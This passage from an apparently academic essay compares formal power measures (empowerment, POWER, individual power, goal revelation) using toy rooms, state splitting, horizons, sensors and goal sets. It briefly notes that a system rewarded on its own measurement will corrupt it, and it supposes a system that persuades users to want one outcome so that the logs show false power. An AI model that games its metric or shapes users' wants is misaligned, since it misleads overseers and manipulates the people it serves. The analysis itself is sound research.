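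The logs also have to record which goal each user was pursuing, and any error in that record carries over into the floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system to raise this figure, because a system rewarded on its own measurement will corrupt the measurement.

### Splitting one outcome into ten

A modeller has to decide what counts as a separate end state in each room. Suppose the modeller describes A2 in more detail and splits it into ten variants, such as ten positions in which a door might come to rest. In one version of the room, the second lever leads to a random variant, and in the other, the occupant can choose the variant.

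| | room A | A2 split, no choice | A2 split, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| possible end states | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 3.46 |
| POWER | 0.667 | 0.629 | 0.917 |
| individual power, exponent 1 (bits) | 1 | 1 | 3.46 |
| individual power, exponent 2 (bits) | 1 | 0.138 | 3.46 |
| goal revelation (bits) | 1 | 0.439 | 3.46 |

In the middle column, only the description has changed. Empowerment correctly stays the same, because the occupant's two levers are as easy to tell apart as before. POWER falls because each variant now has its own random reward, so the second lever gives an average of ten rewards, which is seldom very high. Individual power at an exponent of 2 falls almost to zero, because each variant is now a goal that she attains only one time in ten. Goal revelation falls because ten of her eleven goals lead her to pull the same lever.

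Splitting a state into variants raises every score if the agent can choose freely among them, however little the variants matter. Thorstad's Dreamland example replaces a robot's off state with connected states in which the robot counts sheep. His objection to POWER also applies to empowerment, since a robot in a Dreamland of eight states has about 3 bits of empowerment.

Ji and colleagues partly fix the problem of splits that the agent can't control. They give every state a weight and draw its reward from a normal distribution whose variance is 1 divided by that weight. If someone splits a state in two, each half gets half the weight and twice the variance, so the average reward from visiting the halves at random has the same variance as the original state's reward.

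When every reward has a variance of 1, splitting A2 into ten variants lowers the average reward from the better lever in room A from 0.564 to 0.418. With weights of 1/2 for A1 and 1/20 for each variant of A2, the average is 0.798 both before and after the split. If all eleven end states get equal weights instead, it rises to 1.388. The remedy therefore works only if whoever sets the weights knows that ten of the eleven states used to be one.

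The weights also affect a result by Ji and colleagues about a nearly identical pair of rooms, in which each of the three levers reaches its own end state 23 times in 30 (77%). They found that the room with two sure outcomes has more empowerment, while the room with three uncertain ones is better for someone who will learn the rewards only later. But they give the end states of each room equal weights, which makes the variance of each reward 2 in the first room and 3 in the second. The average reward is then 0.798 in the first room and 0.953 in the second. If every reward had the same variance in both rooms, say 1, the averages would be 0.564 and 0.550, and the first room would be better on both measures.

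### How far ahead, through which sensors, and how precisely

Changing the horizon can change which position has the highest empowerment. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment on grids divided by a wall with a small opening. At a discount factor of 0.5, which makes the agent look only a step or two ahead, the middle of each half could score highest. At 0.95, the highest scores were at the opening, wherever it was, because an agent that looks far enough ahead has the most empowerment where it can quickly reach either half.

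POWER also changes with the discount factor. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can stay in its current state for good or step into a neighbouring state that sends it straight back. With uniform rewards, the POWER of the current state is 0.667 for a completely impatient agent and falls towards 0.583 as the agent becomes patient. It falls because a patient agent can collect the neighbouring state's reward only every other step, even when that reward is higher.

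For goals such as never entering a certain room, a longer horizon makes success less likely. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of entering by accident at each step. She succeeds 90% of the time over ten steps and 37% over a hundred. The formulas don't determine the right horizon, so it is best to calculate a score over several horizons and see whether the ranking changes.

Sensors matter for empowerment in a way that they don't for POWER or individual power. An occupant of room B who can't tell B2 from B3 loses empowerment but keeps her POWER and individual power, because she still knows which lever to pull and still ends up in the same place.

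Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows at the start. Salge and colleagues look for the simplest description of the agent's situation that leaves its empowerment as high as if it knew everything. The walker coming out of the revolving door only needs to know which side of the street she is on. This method removes details that make no difference to control but keeps any that do, even those about a useless switch.

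In continuous worlds, the score can depend mostly on the sensor's precision. The score of the robot finger with 1,000 positions drops from about 10 bits to 6.6 if we treat every ten neighbouring positions as one. The proof by Ji and colleagues shows that those bits may make little difference to reward. If all the positions lie within a millimetre of one point, and a task's reward changes by at most 1 per metre, no two positions differ in reward by more than 0.002.

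POWER has the same problem if neighbouring positions get independent rewards. The robot's POWER would then be 0.999, although for tasks like these it should be close to 0.5, the score of an agent with no choice. The usual remedy with empowerment is to add noise, and with POWER one could require nearby positions to have similar rewards. Both remedies involve judging how small a difference can still matter.

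### Which rewards and which goals

Suppose a hall has eight doors, each leading to a different room, so a person in the hall has 3 bits of empowerment. If all she might care about is whether she gets out of the hall, every door is equally good and having a choice among them is worth nothing to her. The result that Ji and colleagues proved for unevenly spread rewards is based on this idea.

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by counting how many rearrangements of a reward function rank one state above another. They acknowledge that this gives every rearrangement equal weight, although a designer might be much more likely to write some than others. The count also compares only two states at a time. If four of six rearrangements rank the lobby above the dock and four rank the dock above the off switch, as few as two may rank all three in that order.

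For individual power, the set of goals plays the same role as the reward distribution. At an exponent of 1, room B scores higher if the occupant's possible goals are to reach particular end states. Suppose instead that her five possible goals are to avoid each of the five end states in the two rooms. In room A she can avoid any of them for certain, which gives her log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In room B she can avoid A1 and A2 for certain but each of the others only 90% of the time, which gives her 2.23 bits. Room A now scores higher at either exponent.

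Her score changes if we count a goal that she has already attained. Heitzig and Potham require her to have such a goal from the start, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues exclude it because it would give no information about her. In the decayed version of room B, her individual power at an exponent of 2 is −1.585 bits if we exclude such goals, and 0.415 bits if we add the goal of being in the room.

Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the set of goals from what large language models have learned about people's goals in general. The robot would then not have to guess what a particular person wants. But the set would overrepresent whatever goals the training text overrepresents, and it might omit goals that few people write about.

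### Power over people, shaped wants and whose power counts

The scores in the first table don't distinguish between power over people and power over things. A manager who can send an employee to any of four sites has 2 bits of empowerment, the same as if she could put a chair in any of four corners.

Heitzig and Potham's total includes the employee's power as well as the manager's, but it doesn't depend on which of them has which score. Suppose they have the same four possible goals, one for each site where the employee could be. If the employee decides, he has 2 bits of individual power, and the manager, who gets her choice one time in four, has −2 bits at an exponent of 2. If the manager decides, their scores are swapped and the total stays the same. A designer could fix this by giving each person goals only about their own life, but would then have to decide what counts as part of each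 person's life.

Lukes worried that the powerful might shape what other people want. If somebody persuades the occupant of room A not to want A2, none of the measures registers it, because each either ignores goals or covers A2 whether she wants it or not. The scores therefore avoid Sen's problem of people who have learned to want little, but they also miss the persuader's influence.

Suppose instead that somebody convinces her that the second lever is dangerous, so she never pulls it, whatever she wants. Her empowerment is still 1 bit and her POWER is still 0.667, but her individual power and goal revelation both fall from 1 bit to 0 because they depend on how she would actually act. Individual power can therefore detect a false belief that stops her from pursuing a goal, if the robot's model of her is accurate.

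The floor computed from logs can be badly wrong when someone has shaped people's wants. Suppose a system always does the same thing and has persuaded all its users to want that one outcome out of eight possible goals. Every session succeeds and satisfies one goal, so the formula gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the highest possible score. The users' real goal revelation is zero, because they all want the same thing and nothing they do makes a difference. The theorem requires the eight goals to be equally common, so it doesn't apply here. But someone reading the logs could easily forget that condition and mistake luck for power, as Dahl feared would happen with chameleon senators.

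Any total also depends on whom it includes and how it weighs them, and the weights can change with how the modeller describes the end states. Suppose two women each stand in a room like room A. In Heitzig and Potham's total, with the usual aversion to inequality (ξ = 1), each contributes 1/2 to the sum that the robot tries to keep small. If the modeller splits one woman's second end state into ten variants that she can choose between, her contribution falls to 1/11, and the robot will tend to help the other woman first. If she can't choose between the variants, her contribution rises to 0.909 at an exponent of 2, and the robot will treat her as the worse off of the two, although both have the same two levers.
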